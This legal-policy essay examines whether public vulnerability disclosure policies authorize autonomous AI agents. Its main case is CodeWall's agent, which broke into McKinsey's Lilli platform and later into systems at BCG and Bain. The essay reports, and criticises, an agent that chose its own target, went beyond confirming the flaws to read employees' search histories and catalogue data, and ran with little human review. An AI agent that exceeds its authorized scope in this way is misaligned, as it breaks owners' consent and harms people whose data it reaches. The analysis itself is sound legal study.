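# When a public policy authorizes an autonomous agent to act on someone else's computer

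## The McKinsey case and the law it raises

Many organisations publish documents that tell outsiders what they may do with the organisation's computers. A company may invite strangers to look for security flaws, promise not to sue those who follow its rules, or set conditions for using its website. Autonomous agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one, now read these documents and act on them. It is unsettled whether such a document can authorize what an agent then decides to do. Authorization here means legally effective permission to use a computer in a given way. Under anti-hacking statutes, access without it is unlawful, so a security test that would help a system's owner can be a crime if it is unauthorized.

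An autonomous agent's break-in at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company in February 2026 drew public attention to this question. The agent's maker cited McKinsey's own published policy as permission.

### CodeWall and Lilli

The target was Lilli, an internal AI platform that McKinsey launched in 2023. Staff use it to chat with a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. The agent belonged to CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, was its only employee at the time.

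Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that he prompted a model to find high-profile organisations that had public guidelines on disclosing security flaws and met a few other criteria. The agent proposed McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, it cited the firm's public disclosure policy, which would keep the work "within guardrails", and its recent update to Lilli.

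CodeWall gave the agent a domain name, with no login or inside information. On 28 February the agent found that part of Lilli answered requests from anyone on the internet, and a long-known type of programming flaw there gave it access to the database behind the platform. CodeWall said the agent gained full read and write access in under two hours. Price said this cost $20 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models.

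CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey's head of information security acknowledged the email and asked for evidence, and the firm closed the open access points and took a development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. According to Price, McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the text and agreed on the publication date. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey dated the alert to the end of February, a minor discrepancy with CodeWall's account.

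McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) followed on 11 March. The firm confirmed the flaw, said that "a security researcher" had alerted it, and said that it had fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence of access to client data by "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". Read literally, the word "other" implies that CodeWall was unauthorized. The wording of a press statement may be loose, but nothing else in it addresses whether McKinsey had permitted the test.

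### What the agent could reach and what it read

Most of CodeWall's large figures describe what the agent could reach. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a commentary by the security analyst Kiledjian (2026), distinguished three things that CodeWall had conflated: data that an intruder could in theory reach, data that the agent actually accessed, and data that it demonstrably took. CodeWall published no screenshots, file fingerprints or other proof, so its totals might be records that the agent retrieved or only row counts that it inferred from the database's structure.

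| Data | CodeWall's figure | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Within reach; number read unknown |
| Files | 728,000 | File names and download addresses; access to the contents in dispute |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Within reach; by CodeWall's account the agent saw at least one real employee identifier |
| Employees' search histories | None given | CodeWall wrote that the agent read individual histories |
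| AI configurations, including system prompts | 95 | Within reach, and open to alteration |

CodeWall listed 728,000 files by type and wrote that each file name came with a direct download address. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". An intruder could also have rewritten the system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how Lilli answers, for every consultant at the firm. *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, a September review (Choda, 2026), notes that CodeWall does not claim to have altered any of these prompts.

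McKinsey's denial is also limited to client data and clients' confidential information. It doesn't cover employees' messages and searches, so both the denial and CodeWall's claim to have read some employees' records can be true. CodeWall described the exercise as "verification-only" and told the Financial Times that the agent had stopped trying to access files by itself once it found the problems. Nobody outside the two companies has published confirmation of this.

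CodeWall advertised the operation as having "no human-in-the-loop", meaning that no person had to review or approve the agent's work at a stated point. But Price had written the selection rule, and one of its conditions was a public disclosure policy. When the agent cited McKinsey's policy, it was reporting that McKinsey met a condition Price had set, not independently judging that the policy allowed the intrusion. CodeWall also wrote that "we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it", so a person seems to have chosen to go ahead after the suggestion, even if no one supervised what came next.

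Price told The Stack that CodeWall reported the flaw "along with requesting safe harbor", a promise of protection from legal action. By then the agent had already been inside the database. Price may have wanted written confirmation of protection he believed the policy already gave, or he may have been unsure that it gave any. He did not say whether McKinsey granted the request.

Within weeks, CodeWall repeated the exercise on McKinsey's two main rivals, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain & Company. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, published on 31 March, makes the human role clearer than in the McKinsey case. The agent flagged BCG, and "we agreed with the assessment and turned it loose". The warehouse held employment records on hundreds of millions of people, which BCG had licensed from outside vendors. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*,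 published on 13 April, describes a similar case with one legally important difference. At Bain, the agent logged in with a username and password it had found in a publicly available file, whereas at McKinsey and BCG the entry point required no login. CodeWall invoked disclosure guidelines for both BCG and Bain, and both firms fixed the flaws.

Observers have described the McKinsey episode in conflicting ways. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records it as "unauthorized access", while Choda called it a research disclosure rather than a criminal breach. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, from October 2026, also called the intrusion "unauthorized", but described the agents CodeWall now sells as working "within authorized scopes". None of these labels carries legal weight. Neither McKinsey's statement nor the later coverage mentions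 a lawsuit or a criminal charge, so no court has considered whether the access was authorized.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main U.S. anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. CodeWall is a London company, so British law may also apply to its conduct, but the CFAA has shaped most of the argument about disclosure policies.

The provision closest to the McKinsey case is § 1030(a)(2). In the official text from GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, the offence has these elements:

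- a person intentionally accesses a computer;
- the person does so "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access";
- the person thereby obtains information from a "protected computer" (financial records and information from federal agencies form two separate categories).

The wording was the same when CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the code, last checked it for updates on 11 November 2026. Congress defined "protected computer" to include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, whether or not it is secured. That covers practically everything on the internet.

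Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" but not "without authorization". A person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with authorization and then using that access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. If McKinsey's policy opened certain systems to testing but not Lilli, the agent would have had no permission to enter Lilli, and the charge would be access without authorization. If the policy did cover Lilli but allowed testers only to confirm that a flaw existed, an agent that went on to read employees' search histories might have exceeded its authorized access. How far such written limits count is disputed.

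The case would mainly depend on authorization. Most of the other elements look easy to prove, because CodeWall published the evidence. It wrote that it had aimed an agent at a live commercial system and got production data back. A defendant could still dispute intent, since software chose the individual steps, but that argument belongs with the question of who is liable.

Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA also punishes damage to computers, defined as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An agent that rewrote Lilli's prompts would have risked a charge under that section, while one that only read data would ordinarily face a charge under § 1030(a)(2) alone.

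The same conduct can lead to a criminal case or a civil one. Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case, and they must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. A first offence under § 1030(a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The first condition would be a problem for a security start-up like CodeWall, which ended its McKinsey post with an invitation to book a sales call. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* described the hack as doubling as a calling card.

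Under § 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may bring a civil suit for compensation or a court order, which requires a lower standard of proof than a criminal case. The claimant must also show one of five listed kinds of harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. McKinsey therefore has until about the end of February 2028 to sue over the Lilli break-in.

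McKinsey can give up its own right to sue, but not the government's power to prosecute. If its published words amount to authorization, however, an element of the offence is missing, and neither a prosecutor nor a civil claimant has a case under § 1030(a)(2). Telling researchers they are authorized therefore protects them more than promising not to take legal action against them, although one policy can do both.

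### The documents and the parties

A **vulnerability disclosure policy** is a public document that tells outsiders how to report security flaws and, in some cases, what testing the owner allows. If the owner also pays for valid reports, the program is a bug bounty. The company HackerOne hosts such programs for other organisations, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* require each security team to publish a policy that states the scope of the research and the conditions for taking part. Scope means the systems, methods and data that the policy opens to testing.

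The name of a document is a poor guide to how much it permits. *Responsible Disclosure*, a page from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, gives an email address for reports but prohibits active security testing without prior written approval. The security company NCC Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states that it is "not an invitation to actively scan" the company's systems. A filter for "organisations with a public disclosure policy" would include both companies, although neither invites outsiders to actively test its systems.

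DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) described McKinsey's HackerOne program as inviting ethical hackers to probe "designated" McKinsey systems, with the option of publishing once the firm has issued a fix. The program therefore offers much more than an address for reports, but whether it authorized the hack depends on which systems McKinsey designated. DHInsights treated the hack as part of the program. Kiledjian was more careful, noting that neither CodeWall nor the independent reporting had confirmed that Lilli's production systems were in scope.

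A **safe harbor clause** is the part of a policy in which an organization declares compliant research authorized or promises not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* urges companies to do both clearly for good-faith security research, on the grounds that the law is unclear without such a clause. The clause normally protects only researchers who follow the policy's rules. McGraw Hill's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, for example, promises not to pursue researchers who follow its guidelines, one of which is to stop and report immediately if they encounter personally identifiable information.

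Broad clauses seem to be rare among the largest companies. In June 2026, diostatus (2026), an unsigned web page that grades the Fortune 100, rated only one company as having a full safe harbor that explicitly invites testing. The graders worked directly from policy text for only 22 of the companies, so the count is rough.

**Terms of service** are the conditions that a website or service sets for its ordinary users. They often restrict automated access, and companies rarely write them with security research in mind. A company can invite testing in its disclosure policy and forbid the same acts in its terms. Many safe harbor clauses deal with this conflict by waiving the terms to the extent that they would block research the policy allows. Without a waiver, an agent that reads both documents has to decide which one governs.

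Four groups have a stake in how these documents apply. The **system owner**, here McKinsey, is the organisation that published the policy and owns the computer the agent enters. The **operator** is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its goal. The **developer** is the company that built the agent or the model inside it. CodeWall was both the operator and a developer, since it built the agent. It was billed for tokens, which suggests that the underlying model came from another company, which would also be a developer.

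The fourth group is the people whose data the system holds, and they sign none of the documents. They included the employees whose searches the agent read at McKinsey and, in the BCG case, workers around the world who had probably never heard of the warehouse. An owner's consent may not cover them. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* put third parties' systems and data off limits and outside the safe harbor, and much of the data CodeWall reported reaching at BCG was licensed to BCG by other companies.

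Four views compete on whether a public document of this kind authorizes an agent's self-chosen acts:

- A published disclosure policy is itself permission, and it covers anyone who follows its rules, whether they test by hand or through an agent.
- Such a policy invites only people, or software under a person's supervision, and an agent that picks its own target and steps falls outside the invitation.
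- Written policies matter little either way, because access becomes unauthorized when someone gets past a technical barrier such as a login.
- The agent is a tool, as a browser is, and the only permission that counts is the one its user holds.

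## The view that a published disclosure policy is permission

When The Stack asked Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, whether an unsolicited test might get his company into legal trouble, he answered that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's published policy, and that in his view this "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines".

Price claimed that McKinsey had given permission and that CodeWall had kept to the terms. His argument depends on both claims. His view is most persuasive where a company expressly grants permission, as some large companies now do.

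### What a full safe harbor clause does

A full safe harbor clause has five parts, each with a different legal effect. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* for its bug bounty program summarise most of them.

The most important part is the declaration that research is authorized. GitHub treats research "conducted consistent with this policy" as authorized conduct under the CFAA and under state laws such as section 502(c) of California's penal code. Legally, GitHub is consenting to the research. Whether a company gave permission is largely a question of fact, and the declaration is strong evidence that it did, although the company's reading of the statutes does not bind a court. The consent also has to exist when the access takes place. Price asked McKinsey for safe harbor when he reported the flaw. By granting it, McKinsey could have given up its own claims against CodeWall, but it could not have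 changed whether the agent had permission the day before.

Testers also face a risk under copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, so a tester who gets around a login may face a DMCA claim on top of a hacking claim. GitHub waives any DMCA claim over the measures that protect the applications in scope, but it can't waive claims that belong to other companies or to developers whose code is on the site. The DMCA also has an exception for good-faith security testing, in § 1201(j). It requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, which the declaration of authorization helps a tester show.

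Anyone who joins GitHub's bounty program must agree to the company's ordinary terms of service, and the safe harbor gives researchers a "limited exemption" from them. GitHub waives its contract rights only for security research, so the exemption does not protect someone who harvests user profiles for a sales list.

The promise not to sue over accidental violations covers conduct outside the consent, so that conduct is still unauthorized. Procter & Gamble's policy uses template wording from the volunteer-run project disclose.io and promises that the company "will not initiate or support legal action" over accidental, good-faith violations. This promise may be enforceable even though the tester paid nothing for it. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, American courts can enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and it would be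 unjust not to enforce it. A tester who read the policy before starting has a much stronger argument for this than one who found it afterwards.

Finally, the company typically promises that if somebody else sues the tester, it will make it known that the tester was following its policy. That gives the tester useful evidence, but the company does not offer to pay for a lawyer or cover damages. Before GitHub shares even non-identifying details of a report with an affected third party, it also notifies the researcher and gets that party's commitment not to take legal action. This precaution may protect the researcher more in practice than the promise of support.

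HackerOne offers its customers a ready-made alternative, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which Caterpillar's program uses. Under this clause, the company treats good-faith security research as "authorized activity" and promises not to take legal action against it. The company also waives conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue testers who bypass technical protections on the applications in scope. The main difference is that protection under GitHub's declaration depends on consistency with GitHub's policy, while protection under the HackerOne clause depends on a general standard of good-faith research.

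### Why such a clause might cover an agent

The owner of a computer decides who may use it, and the CFAA does not require the owner to approve people one at a time. Every public website depends on this. Official advice encourages companies to make disclosure programs just as open. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency, the Dutch and British national cybersecurity centres, and JPCERT/CC, an independent Japanese incident-response organisation. The guidance advises companies not to restrict participation by nationality, age or "other limiting criteria", and to consider accepting anonymous reports. A company that follows this advice has agreed to let people it cannot identify test its systems, so it would have trouble arguing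 later that its permission depended on who or what did the testing.

The wording of the clauses supports the same reading. GitHub authorizes "activities", and its conditions concern which systems a tester touches, how much traffic the tester sends and what happens to any personal data. An agent can meet or break those conditions just as a person can. Security testers have used scanners for decades without anyone approving each request. Some policies limit automated tools, but a limit on how people use a tool implies that they may use it. Real attackers have AI agents, and CISA and its partners recommend that companies allow methods that "mimic real-world threat actor behavior".

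On this account, the "you" in a safe harbor clause is the operator, who starts the agent, benefits from the permission and answers for any breach of its terms. The agent therefore does not need to accept anything. Similarly, someone who uses bidding software at an online auction is still the bidder. CodeWall acted as an ordinary researcher with an unusual tool would. It launched the agent, reported the flaw and agreed on a publication date with McKinsey.

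Another argument for this view is fairness, since the company writes the policy and could add a sentence excluding autonomous agents at any time. American courts tend to read an ambiguous standard-form contract against the party that drafted it. That rule fits the promises in a safe harbor clause better than the consent to access, because consent depends on what the owner actually permitted. Still, an ambiguous invitation would help a criminal defendant, because prosecutors must prove that the unauthorized access was intentional.

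Consent also matters in British law. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access is unauthorized if they are not entitled to control that kind of access and do not have consent to it from someone who is. A public policy could supply that consent, but because the consent must cover the kind of access in question, the company could argue that it agreed to a different sort of testing.

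The argument is weakest on acceptance. Price selected for organisations that had disclosure guidelines, which is not the same as checking what the guidelines allow. To accept an offer on its terms, the operator has to learn the terms, or at least make sure that the agent learns and follows them. Price says that CodeWall followed McKinsey's guidelines, but it is unconfirmed whether those guidelines covered Lilli.

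### The "good-faith effort" standard

The U.S. government has adopted a version of this view for its own systems. In 2020 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires civilian executive branch agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. CISA's template for those agencies contains a safe harbor clause that the 2026 guide repeats, almost word for word, as a sample for private companies.

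If a researcher makes "a good-faith effort to comply with this policy", the sample clause commits the company to consider the research authorized, work with the researcher to resolve the problem quickly, and not recommend or pursue legal action. If a third party sues over activities "conducted in accordance with this policy", the company will also make the authorization known. According to CISA and its partners, a safe harbor clarifies that the policy authorizes researchers' activities under anti-hacking laws. That is close to Price's position, and it comes from four government agencies and JPCERT/CC, but none of them decides what the CFAA means. They also present the clause as a starting point for a company's lawyers.

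The word "effort" could matter a great deal for agents. Suppose an operator gives an agent the correct list of permitted systems, and the agent follows a link to a server not on the list. Under a clause that authorizes only research *consistent* with the policy, that step is unauthorized. Even if the company has promised not to sue over accidents, a prosecutor could still bring a charge. Under the sample clause, the operator can argue that the research remained authorized because the effort to comply was genuine. This much broader protection suits a tool whose individual steps the operator can't predict.

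However, the company has committed to speak up in a third party's lawsuit only for activities that complied with the policy. It has not promised this support to an operator whose agent strayed onto someone else's server, even though that operator would need it most.

The sample clause does not define what counts as an effort to comply when software does the testing. Presumably the operator would have to read the policy, turn its scope and stopping rules into limits on the agent, and monitor the agent to some extent. Choosing a target because it has a policy and leaving the rest to the agent would be weak evidence of such an effort.

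### Whether CodeWall stayed within the guidelines

Price's second claim is harder to defend than his first, at least if McKinsey's rules resembled the usual ones. CISA and its partners advise companies to let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists. They also suggest prohibiting researchers from copying data or repeatedly accessing the system. GitHub has a rule for SQL injection, the type of flaw that CodeWall's agent found, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary request. Researchers who find one must limit the number of rows they retrieve. If they come across personal information, they must report the flaw immediately and not try to reach any other data.

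According to CodeWall's account, quoted in The Stack, the agent made fifteen attempts, learning a little more about the database from each error message, until live production data came back. Most disclosure policies would probably tolerate that much. The agent had already shown that the database was open, but it went on to combine the injection with a second flaw that let it fetch other people's records, and it read individual employees' search histories.

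CodeWall could reply that the second step revealed how serious the problem was. Researchers often make this argument, and bounty programs tend to pay more for serious flaws. But GitHub doesn't accept the argument for personal data, because its own security team assesses how far the exposure goes. If McKinsey had a similar rule, its permission would have covered only the first part of the agent's run.

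### A place to report is not an invitation to test

*The disclose.io Maturity Model* grades disclosure programs on six levels, from 0 for no contact at all to 5 for a full safe harbor with a timetable for publishing flaws. It describes level 3, where a company promises not to take legal action, with the words "You can report safely. Testing is a different question." A researcher does not have clear permission to test until level 4. Programs at StoneX, Citigroup, Walmart and Boeing are examples of the intermediate levels.

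| Level | Example | What a tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1: contact only | StoneX, a financial firm, lists an email address for security reports | Somewhere to send a report |
| 2: basic policy | Citigroup states that its program "should not be construed as encouragement or permission" to hack its systems | An express refusal of permission |
| 3: partial safe harbor | Walmart "will not take legal action against" researchers who find and report flaws under its policy | Protection from a suit by Walmart, with permission to test at most implied |
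| 4: full safe harbor | Boeing considers activities that follow its policy to "constitute authorized access under anti-hacking laws" | Consent to test within the policy's limits |

Walmart's wording is the hard case because it promises not to sue people who discover flaws. The company must expect somebody to discover them, and one could read that as implied permission to look for them. But people also find flaws by accident. State Farm's policy addresses anyone who has "noticed" a security issue while using its website or app, and its promise of no legal action makes sense for a customer who never meant to test anything. An operator who sends an agent to attack a system needs more than a promise not to sue.

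The levels do not correspond exactly to the legal question of whether access was authorized. CISA's sample clause declares research authorized but does not waive terms-of-service or DMCA claims, so it falls somewhere between levels 3 and 4. Only the declaration matters for a charge of unauthorized access, so a tester with that clause has a better defence under the CFAA than one with Walmart's promise, even if both policies get the same grade.

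Many companies have not reached even the lower levels. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws. The other 168 had some kind of document, but this could be just a contact address with a few lines of text. So at most 64% of these companies authorize testing, and the share is probably far lower.

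The picture is similar among large American companies. *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report security*, from the newsletter *this week in security*, describes a manual check of the Fortune 100's websites. Of these companies, 65% had some form of disclosure policy or bug bounty, while 30% had no clear way to report a flaw.

None of these figures is a count of policies that authorize testing. Only a minority of large companies expressly permit it, but the practice is not rare. The unsigned June 2026 tally that credited only one Fortune 100 company with a full safe harbor was too low, since Meta, Boeing, Procter & Gamble and Prudential all say that research complying with their policies is authorized under anti-hacking law. Wells Fargo calls such research "authorized conduct" in a shorter clause.

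### What the owner cannot give away

Even the broadest clause can give permission only on the company's own behalf. GitHub warns researchers that it "cannot bind any third party". It also says that other companies operate some of the sites on its subdomains, and that researchers should leave those sites alone.

This is a serious limit today because a company rarely owns all the computers its service runs on. The Stack reported that CodeWall's description of Lilli included storage paths for Amazon's S3 cloud service and more than 266,000 document stores at OpenAI. A business that rents cloud space can normally let someone test what it has built there, within the host's rules, but it cannot give permission to break into the host. CodeWall did not report that its agent entered Amazon's or OpenAI's own systems, but an agent that follows every path it finds could move from the customer's part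 of the service to the host's without any obvious sign that it had done so.

If the owner validly authorized the access, customers and employees whose data the system holds would have difficulty suing under the CFAA. They may still have claims under privacy law, trade secret law or their own contracts, and the owner can't waive those claims for them.

The owner's consent helps the operator against a criminal charge only for access that the consent covered. When an agent goes beyond the policy, the operator has only the owner's promise not to sue, which does not protect against prosecution.

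## The view that such policies invite only supervised people

HackerOne, which hosts McKinsey's disclosure program, calls AI assistants and agents that look for security flaws "hackbots". Under its *Code of Conduct*, hackbots "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner". CodeWall cited McKinsey's disclosure policy but advertised its McKinsey operation as having no human in the loop, so its agent appears to have broken HackerOne's rule.

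Critics who hold this view read a disclosure policy as a conditional invitation. The owner opens some of its systems on stated terms, and someone who ignores those terms has no more permission than someone the owner never invited. Trespass law treats land similarly, in that a farmer who lets people walk across a field has not agreed to let them drive across it.

Some disclosure policies accept vulnerability reports without authorizing anyone to test. The slides for the PCI Security Standards Council talk *When a Hacker Comes Knocking* (2023) list "often no authorization to test for vulnerabilities" among the features of a disclosure policy. According to the council's speaker page *Ilona Cohen*, HackerOne's chief legal officer gave the talk with the lawyer Harley Geiger. Joining HackerOne does not turn a reporting channel into an invitation to test. Britain's Ministry of Housing, Communities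 and Local Government takes part in a HackerOne program, but its staff guidance, *Vulnerability Disclosure and security.txt*, says that this is "not a sign post for security researchers to 'hack' our systems".

### Where HackerOne requires a person

HackerOne's code is undated, but the site carried the current wording on 29 November 2026. The hackbot rules date from February 2025, when HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins wrote in *Welcome, Hackbots* that hackbots must not be fully autonomous "yet". Prins required human oversight because people can misuse hackbots, like any powerful tool. He also described hackbots as lacking the creativity and contextual understanding to exploit a flaw from end to end. That description was out of date a year later, when CodeWall's agent combined two flaws at McKinsey, apparently without help. The current code leaves out the word "yet". However capable agents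 become, somebody still has to answer for what they do and keep false reports away from the companies.

The sentence after the ban on full autonomy is much narrower than the ban itself sounds. It describes a "hacker-in-the-loop" model in which human experts must investigate, validate and confirm every potential flaw before they submit it. Human review therefore comes after the testing and before the report. Elsewhere in the code, HackerOne "permits and encourages" responsible use of AI for reconnaissance, for finding flaws and for building proofs that they are real. It also holds members accountable for their use of "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents", a rule that would make little sense if the code already banned every autonomous agent.

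The narrower reading fits the rest of the code better. Under it, an agent may choose its own steps during a test as long as a person checks the result before it goes to the company. The first sentence could still be read as a separate, wider ban, since it does not mention submission.

Members also "must always review the program policy before engaging on a particular program". HackerOne does not say whether an agent may do this review for the member. But it requires hackbot operators to exercise due diligence over compliance with each program's policy, and an operator who has never looked at the policy would have trouble showing that diligence. The code does not require a person to choose the target or approve individual steps.

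XBOW, a company with an AI agent of the same name, worked within this system. In the February 2025 announcement, Prins quoted the agent's makers as saying they had submitted 65 reports since the previous September, 20 of them on critical flaws, and had reached 11th place on HackerOne's US ranking. Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* reported that by July XBOW led that ranking, which measures researchers' reputation on the platform. From February, the rules required people to confirm each of XBOW's findings before submission. XBOW had also built "validators", which Prins presented as a possible answer to hallucinated flaws and false positives.

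XBOW's success suggests that human review is a workable condition even for an agent that finds many flaws. It is weaker evidence about permission, because a validator, or a person doing the same job, checks whether a flaw is real but not necessarily whether the agent was allowed to touch the system where it found the flaw.

The human-review rule is hard to use as a test of whether access was authorized, because permission has to exist when the agent enters the computer and the review comes later. It is hard to see how Monday's access could become unlawful because an operator forgot to check a report on Tuesday. A company can sensibly make a promise not to sue depend on how the tester behaves afterwards, but consent to access needs conditions that the tester can meet or break at the time of access, such as limits on systems, methods and data.

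HackerOne's code is also an agreement between HackerOne and its members, separate from the system owner's permission unless the owner's own policy adopts the code. HackerOne punishes breaches with sanctions on the platform. It lists "Educational" as the response to a first case of unsafe testing and a permanent ban only for the sixth, although it reserves the right to be harsher. Submitting poor reports on a large scale, including through misuse of AI, brings a final warning at once. A company or a prosecutor could respond more harshly, but HackerOne evidently does not treat every breach of its code as a break-in.

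### Limits that companies write themselves

The policies of individual companies give the conditional-invitation view firmer support, because the owner itself sets the limits. Three consulting firms set them differently. NCC Group states that its policy is not an invitation to scan, because its monitoring will detect a scan and its staff will have to spend time investigating it. AlixPartners uses the U.S. government's template, which authorizes research done in a good-faith effort to comply, but narrows that permission. BCG limits what testers may reach but has no rule about automation.

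| Firm | Automated tools | Once the tester finds a flaw | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC Group | No automated vulnerability scanners | Report it immediately | No downloading, changing or deleting the firm's data |
| AlixPartners | "Large scans using automated tools are strictly prohibited" | Stop and notify the firm | No authorization to access company or client data |
| BCG | No rule | Stop testing that flaw and report it | No access to any third party's systems or data; testers must state that they have not accessed customers' or users' personal data |

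A ban on scanners may not cover an agent. A conventional scanner sends a standard set of requests to everything it can find. CodeWall's agent needed only fifteen attempts to work out the database query at McKinsey, which is less traffic than a busy employee might generate. But an agent usually has to find a promising target first. In the BCG case, according to CodeWall, the agent found thousands of subdomains, endpoints and services before it chose one portal. A rule against large automated scans would probably cover much of that survey but not the break-in that followed.

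AlixPartners' rule on data is more awkward for an agent's operator. The firm's permission covers every system under its main web domain, but the policy denies any authorization to access company or client data. An agent could therefore attack a permitted system by a permitted method and still lose its permission by opening one confidential record. AlixPartners also says it will hold the tester liable for damage from the disclosure of such data.

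NCC Group does not invite active scanning, but it seems ready to tolerate some testing by people who mean well. The same page says that "testing in good faith will not lead to prosecution".

BCG also offers forgiveness. It promises not to pursue people "for accessing our systems without authorization" if they follow its terms, which implies that their access is still unauthorized. Even a tester who kept every rule would therefore have BCG's promise but not its clear consent.

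CodeWall said that it ran its agent under BCG's disclosure guidelines. Its conduct can be compared with the version that BCG published in September 2026, though the terms may have been different in March. If they were the same, CodeWall broke at least two of them. Testers must stop as soon as they identify a flaw, but after the agent found an endpoint that ran database queries for anyone, it went on to catalogue the warehouse in detail, down to the consulting cases of 399 named employees. Much of the data also belonged to outside vendors, which put it outside the program. CodeWall did notify BCG on the day of the discovery, and BCG commented on drafts of the published account. That cooperation may explain why BCG has not complained in public, but it does not bring the access within the terms.

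### The McKinsey case, condition by condition

The accounts by CodeWall, The Stack, Kiledjian and DHInsights all mention McKinsey's policy, but none quotes its rules on scope, automation or data. It is therefore unknown whether some of the conditions were met, though CodeWall's own statements provide much of the evidence needed to assess others.

The policy's scope is the most important unknown. Edward Kiledjian based his objection on it in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, published the day after CodeWall's post. He wrote that a disclosure policy is "not blanket authorization to enumerate a production database" (list and explore the contents of a live database). The Decoder also called it debatable whether the policy covered this, but it was citing Kiledjian, so its doubt is not independent of his.

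Kiledjian did not show that Lilli was out of scope, and did not claim to. The reference to "designated" systems in DHInsights also does not settle whether it was. CodeWall could have answered the objection by quoting the line of the policy that covered the platform, but its published account does not do so. That omission counts against CodeWall in a public argument, but in a criminal trial prosecutors would have to prove that McKinsey had not given permission.

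Whether McKinsey allowed automated testing is also unknown. HackerOne's own hackbot rules had been in force for a year by then, but it is unclear whether they bound CodeWall. HackerOne's code applies to people who take part in programs on its platform, and CodeWall says it reported the flaw by email. If CodeWall never submitted anything through HackerOne, it may never have agreed to the rules. In that case, breaking them would not be a breach of contract, but CodeWall's claim to permission would be little stronger. That claim relies on McKinsey's invitation, which is subject to any conditions McKinsey attached.

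CodeWall says that it limited access to the minimum necessary to confirm each flaw, "determine the scope and impact" and document the evidence. AlixPartners allows a tester only to confirm the flaw. HackerOne is more permissive, objecting to exploiting a flaw "beyond what is necessary to show impact" unless the customer has agreed in advance. Its examples of going too far are dumping a database and accessing excessive amounts of internal information.

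Reading the employees' search histories is hard to justify even under HackerOne's standard. One record, or a test account, would have been enough to show that the second flaw worked, and CodeWall does not say how many histories the agent read. A rule like AlixPartners' would not have permitted the agent to read even one.

The evidence conflicts on whether a person validated the findings. Price told The Register, in a remark that Fanatical Futurist's *McKinsey's internal AI gets hacked by researchers using new AI pentest tools* (2026) repeats, that the process was "fully autonomous from researching the target, analyzing, attacking, and reporting". Taken literally, this means that nobody checked the report before it went out, which HackerOne forbids. Other details point to some human involvement. CodeWall dates the 27 documented findings to 28 February and the email to McKinsey to 1 March,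 which left time for someone to read them. Price also told The Stack that "we" reported the issue and requested safe harbor, and a founder would probably want to word a request for legal protection himself. "Fully autonomous" was also good advertising for CodeWall, which sells autonomous testing.

CodeWall seems to have most clearly met the condition on publication. HackerOne requires a program's explicit approval before a researcher reveals any details, and Price says McKinsey edited the post and agreed on the date. Kiledjian still thought the disclosure was rushed. He argued that publishing nine days after discovery left little time to finish a forensic review and establish that nobody else had used the flaw earlier.

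He also objected to how the target was chosen. He said an AI system that decides whom to attack, even from a list of organisations with disclosure policies, raises "serious questions about operator control, authorization and liability". As an argument about authorization, this seems weaker than his point about scope. If McKinsey had opened Lilli to testing, it would have mattered little to McKinsey whether a person or a program chose it as a target. The agent's choice matters mainly as evidence of how much care CodeWall took, because Price has not said that anyone there read McKinsey's policy before the agent began.

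### When a policy says nothing about agents

Many companies have written no rule on automation at all, and this is the main reply to the conditional-invitation view. A tester cannot break a condition that the owner never set. The most detailed count is pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an AI tool for security testing. On 6 May 2026 they collected the policies of the 590 programs that a logged-in researcher could see on HackerOne, and sorted them by searching for words such as "automated", "scanner" and "fuzz". They found that:

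- 131 programs (22%) ban automated testing;
- 198 (34%) discourage it or restrict it, for example by limiting the rate of requests;
- 259 (44%) say nothing about it;
- 2 explicitly allow it.

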